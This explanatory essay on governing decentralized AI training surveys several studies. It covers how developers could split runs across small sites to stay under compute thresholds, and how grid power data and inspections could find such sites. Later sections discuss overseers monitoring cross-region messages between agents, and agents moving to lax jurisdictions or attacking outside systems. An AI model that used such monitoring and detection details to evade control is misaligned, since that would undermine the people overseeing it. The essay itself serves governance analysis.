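In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish two ways of training a model at many sites. In distributed training, one organization coordinates all the sites, so a government can still order that organization to stop. In decentralized training, many parties contribute machines and nobody is in charge. The machines check one another's work cryptographically and reorganize when one drops out, so there is no obvious way to shut the network down. No training network was fully decentralized when they wrote, so their concern about shutdown is based on where the technology is heading.

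Kryś and colleagues also expect capable models to spread to more owners, because groups without a large data centre could pool their chips. A developer could avoid reporting rules through "compute structuring", dividing one training run among several cloud companies so that each sees only a small customer.

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated a developer who tries this with privately owned hardware. Rules on AI training often apply above a certain number of operations (individual calculations). The European Union's AI Act sets extra duties above 10²⁵ operations, and California's SB 53 does so above 10²⁶. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ operations and require owners to register any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents.

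The simulated developer keeps every site within the limit of 16, connects the sites at 100 megabits per second with a latency of 100 ms, and trains for up to 740 days. The sites use DiLoCo-style methods and compress their updates 150-fold. The simulator multiplies the losses:

efficiency = factor for infrequent updates × factor for compression × factor for divergence between copies

For a run of 10²⁵ operations at 34 sites, the factors are roughly 0.94, 0.99 and 0.40, giving an efficiency of 37%. The sites must therefore perform about 2.7 times as many operations as a single cluster would. Most of the loss comes from divergence. Two copies of a model may each find a good solution, but the average of the two can be worse than either.

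| Training achieved (operations) | Sites | Efficiency | Single-site run of equal quality | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 2 | 80% | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ | 34 | 37% | 6.4 × 10²⁴ | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 625 | 15% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | $441 million |
| 10²⁶ | 4,706 | 39% | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | $3.8 billion |

The fourth column is lower than the first in most rows because small sites have little memory. They must train a smaller model on more text than is ideal, which wastes computation. In the last row, sites jointly hold one copy of the model, so that row's efficiency isn't directly comparable with the others.

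Rahman concludes that a developer could pass every existing or proposed threshold this way and match current leading models. The table supports the first claim better than the second. For $3.8 billion, the developer would get a model equivalent to one from a well-designed training run of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, the estimated amount used to train GPT-4, a 2023 model. Newer training methods would produce a better model from the same computation, but law-abiding developers would benefit from them too.

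Latency had no significant effect in the simulation, because even a compressed update from a model of 160 billion weights takes nearly three minutes to send at 100 megabits per second. Bandwidth matters far more. The hardware for a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs $13 million with links of 1 gigabit per second, $31 million at 100 megabits and $2.8 billion at 10 megabits. At 100 megabits, spreading the hardware across sites costs about three times as much as using a single cluster.

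These figures are more reliable for small runs than for large ones. Rahman took the efficiency factors from experiments with at most 16 copies of models of up to 16 billion weights. The largest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ operations. The simulated runs of 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ operations are about 2 and 200 times as large. The simulation also assumes that the developer has enough good text and that every site reports on time.

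Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* presents the opposite view, from the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz. They argue that only about a dozen companies own enough computing power to train a leading model, whether at one site or many, so governments can watch those companies' chip purchases. Cloud companies know who rents large amounts of computing, and new fibre between sites requires visible construction. The argument about purchases is strong for the largest runs, since few buyers could spend $3.8 billion on chips unnoticed, but weak for a run of 10²⁴ operations, which needs 32 H100s. The argument about fibre doesn't apply to Rahman's sites, because an ordinary internet connection is enough for them.

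Rahman thinks capping bandwidth or watching internet traffic would achieve little, and recommends chip registers, rewards for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and a limit on each site's memory. The memory limit would raise the cost of a hidden run of 10²⁵ operations by about half and require roughly five times as many sites for a model of the same quality.

One proposed form of chip register uses communication delay to check where chips are. A trusted server sends a chip a question that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. If the reply arrives within 2 ms, the chip must be within 300 km of the server, because light can't make a longer round trip in that time. A slow reply is much weaker evidence, since the chip could be far away or on a bad connection. Most chips already in use lack the necessary firmware, so the method would mainly cover future ones.

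### Finding small sites through the power grid

A site too small for satellites to detect still uses a lot of electricity. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, calculates that 16 H100s and their servers draw about 16 kilowatts, and that cooling brings the total to about 26 kilowatts. An average American household uses 1.2 kilowatts. A site of this size would stand out in a residential area but would be harder to distinguish among commercial buildings, because about 943,000 of them in the US use 25 kilowatts or more on average.

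If a training site has its own meter, inspectors can spot it from its daily pattern of power use. Most businesses use much less power at night, so their load factor (average use divided by peak use) is about 0.5. A training site runs day and night and has a load factor close to 1. In a sample of 796 measured buildings averaging at least 50 kilowatts, only six had a load factor above 0.9 in a typical month. Inspectors could visit nearly all buildings with load factors that high. A developer could imitate a business's power use by training only half the time, but would then need twice as many chips to finish on schedule.

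A site hidden behind the meter of a factory or hospital is much harder to find. Parshall assumes that nobody would notice it if the host's average load is at least five times the site's own. About 235,000 places in the United States could hide 16 chips in this way. Grid data can't show which ones do, so inspectors would have to choose among them at random:

inspections = possible hosts × [1 − (1 − detection goal)^(1 / hidden sites)] ÷ chance that a visit succeeds

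Suppose a run of 10²⁶ operations uses 131 hidden sites, and inspectors want a 95% chance of finding at least one. If they always detect a hidden site when they visit it, they need to inspect about 2.3% of the hosts, which takes 5,300 visits over two years. The next table gives the number of hidden sites, followed by the inspections needed per year.

| Operations in the run | Sites of 16 chips | Sites of 128 chips | Sites of 2,048 chips |
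|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 sites; 24,112 | 2 sites; 8,239 | 1 site; 329 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 sites; 2,649 | 18 sites; 1,627 | 1 site; 329 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 sites; 267 | 174 sites; 181 | 12 sites; 77 |

The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, makes about 30,000 inspections a year, so most of these numbers are feasible. Smaller sites can be hidden in more places, but a large run needs so many of them that inspectors soon find one. A modest run at a few tiny sites is the hardest to detect.

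The site counts are lower than those in Rahman's table because Parshall assumes faster links and, in these rows, as much memory as the developer wants. Parshall's counts come from a modified version of the simulator Rahman used, so neither study is independent confirmation of the other.

The inspection counts are also optimistic. If a visit to the right building finds the chips only half the time, inspectors need about twice as many visits. Parshall also assumes that grid data reveal every site whose host is less than five times its size. A simple test of monthly consumption missed 17 to 26% of these, which roughly doubles the number of buildings to consider. Together, these problems roughly quadruple the number of inspections for a run spread over many sites. A run of 10²⁶ operations at 16-chip sites would then require more than 10,000 inspections a year, and a run of 10²⁵ nearly 100,000.

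The analysis leaves out sites that generate their own electricity. It also assumes the meter readings can be trusted, so it applies to a government policing its own country but not to one checking a rival. It uses measured building loads, but nobody has yet used the method to find a hidden AI site.

The nearest real case is in British Columbia, where cannabis growers stole about 850 gigawatt-hours a year from the utility BC Hydro. Parshall estimates that a typical grower used 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as 16 AI chips. BC Hydro cut the theft by more than 80%, using smart meters and later about 9,000 measurement points on its network. But comparing the power that enters a line with the power customers pay for reveals only theft, so it would miss an AI site that paid its bills.

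### Finding one site and stopping the rest

Closing a single large site ends the training there, but closing one of 131 small sites removes less than 1% of the run's computing power. Fault-tolerant methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo allow the run to continue without that site. Inspectors relying on random visits alone would have to visit about half of the 235,000 possible hosts to find half of the 131 sites.

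Shutting down a dispersed run depends on what inspectors learn at the first site. Invoices, network records and staff might lead them to the others, and Rahman recommends inspecting all suspected sites in a coordinated way instead of one by one. Dispersing the run also means the developer has to trust more people. Parshall expects each 16-chip site to need about one repair by hand a year, and electricians and building staff might also notice something unusual. A worker who helps maintain 50 sites could expose all of them.

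### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

China ordered its Bitcoin mining industry to leave in 2021, which no government has yet done to a large AI industry. Bitcoin miners run specialized machines that compete to extend a blockchain by making enormous numbers of guesses. According to *Explaining Sustained Blockchain Decentralization with Quasi-Experiments* (2025), China had about 44% of the world's mining in the spring of 2021. On 18 June, Sichuan province ordered 26 mining projects to close within two days.

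The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that after the ban, the network's total computing power reached its lowest point on 27 June 2021, at 57 quintillion guesses a second. By 21 December it was back to 194 quintillion, close to its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248 quintillion. Because mining was so concentrated, one government could shut down much of the industry within weeks, but the industry replaced the lost capacity within six months.

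Much of the mining had moved abroad. *The Geopolitics behind the Cryptocurrency Mining in Kazakhstan* (2023) describes trucks full of processors crossing the border from China. By August 2021 Kazakhstan had 18% of the world's mining. US capacity rose from 26 to 43 quintillion guesses a second between June and August.

Some miners stayed in China and hid their location. China's reported share fell to zero in July and August, then jumped to 22% in September. Nobody could have built that much capacity in a month, so the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks many miners had never stopped. Its map relies on internet addresses collected by mining pools (groups of miners that share their rewards), and miners can disguise their addresses by connecting through another country. So the reported zero was probably wrong. The fall in total computing power was real, because that measurement doesn't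 depend on knowing where the machines are.

The hidden operations were often small, scattered and off the grid. Parshall cites a search in Jiangsu province that found 4,502 internet addresses used for mining, with an average load of only 2.4 kilowatts each. The authorities found them through their traffic to mining pools rather than their power use. Blockhead's *China Reclaims Position as Major Bitcoin Mining Hub Despite 2021 Ban* (2025) cites a Reuters report that China had returned to third place, with 14% of the world's mining.

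Bitcoin mining had a special reason to recover after Chinese miners left. *The Unintended Carbon Consequences of Bitcoin Mining Bans* (2024) explains that the network pays out about the same total reward however many machines take part, so the remaining miners earned more per machine and had reason to add capacity. A ban on AI in one country could also attract investment elsewhere by raising prices for AI services there, but no rule fixes the total reward for AI.

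Mining machines also work independently and need little bandwidth. Agents that run separately are more like these machines than like a large training cluster, which would be much harder to load onto trucks and restart in a warehouse because its chips depend on fast links and heavy cooling.

### Training sites and running copies

Most of the rules above concern training, but an agent is a running copy of a trained model. Running a copy takes far less hardware than training. Lockwood estimates that a mainstream model in 2025 needed about eight chips per copy, half the draft treaty's limit for unregistered clusters. At the rate of power use Parshall gives, each copy would draw about 13 kilowatts, half the load of the smallest site in the grid study.

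Inspectors would also learn less from finding one such copy. Sites that train a model together must exchange updates, so each is connected to the others, whereas running copies need not communicate at all. Copies that serve customers may also be busier at some hours than others, which would make their power use look more like an ordinary business's.

A finished model can be moved much faster than mining machines. One with 671 billion weights, at one byte each, takes about nine minutes to send over a 10-gigabit link. If its owner has chips available in another country, the same agents may be running there the afternoon a government closes the first site. A threshold of 10²⁵ training operations doesn't help, because copying a model requires no further training.

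Overseers still have some control over copies that run in large numbers. Kryś and colleagues point out that even when anyone can download a model, running it at scale takes specialized chips, which are mostly in central clusters. Cloud companies could refuse service to an operator whose agents cause harm. Such a refusal would limit a population of millions of agents much more than a group of a few hundred on privately owned chips.

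Transformer notes that part of training may become just as hard to locate if developers rely more on reinforcement learning. Rahman simulated only the earlier stage, training on text, because it is the hardest to spread across sites.

### Failure at one site or several

The features that make a large site easy to shut down also make it fragile. Yang and colleagues warn that a power cut, natural disaster or government intervention can affect all the blockchain operators in one place. Spreading operators across countries limits the effect of such events on the whole network. Power cuts in late 2021 and a week without internet in January 2022 forced miners in Kazakhstan to suspend work, and the country's capacity fell from 27 quintillion guesses a second in October to 25 in January. Worldwide mining still reached its record in February.

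Suppose each site has a 2% chance of a serious failure in a year. An owner with a single site has a 2% chance of losing everything. With four sites that fail independently, the chance of losing all of them in the same year is about one in six million, although the chance that at least one fails rises to nearly 8%. Distance between sites protects against fires and power cuts, but not against a mistake copied to every site. If all four run the same model and there is a 1% chance that it has a dangerous flaw, the chance of a failure everywhere rises to about 1%.

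The effect of adding sites also depends on whether damage stays in one region. A power cut in Virginia does not harm London, but if agents in Virginia attack outside systems or publish dangerous software, London may suffer even if its own agents behave well. In that case, more separate sites mean more places where such damage could start.

Separating agents limits their coordination only if overseers control the links between sites. Messages between agents in one building take milliseconds, and crossing an ocean adds only a fraction of a second. A warning from a monitor in Virginia travels no faster than the agents' own messages, so it would reach London too late to stop a message already sent. If the owner held all messages between regions for ten seconds, a monitor that usually detects trouble within five could cut the link before the messages left. The delay would slow agents that need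 quick answers from another region.

Ownership is separate from the number of sites. A single dominant cluster gives its owner and host country great power over everyone who depends on it. Kryś and colleagues think collectively owned models could counter that power and let people contribute private data without handing it to a company. But they expect the largest computing companies to keep their lead, because these companies can adopt the same training methods and own far more chips.

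Independent regions can try different rules, and people in one region are less exposed to another's mistakes. But agents may move to wherever the rules are loosest. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance lists favourable laws, cheap electricity and available buildings as possible reasons US Bitcoin miners gathered in Georgia, Texas and Kentucky. Requiring approval for risky actions also makes a region's agents slower than its rivals', so its government may face pressure to drop the requirement. These concerns rest on analogy, since none of these studies measured competition between AI regions.

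Regions could agree on a common minimum of checks, as US exchanges did on trading pauses after the flash crash. Each region would then need a way to confirm that the others were carrying out the checks. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the United States and China could verify each other's enforcement. Grid data would help little if the government being checked also ran the meters.
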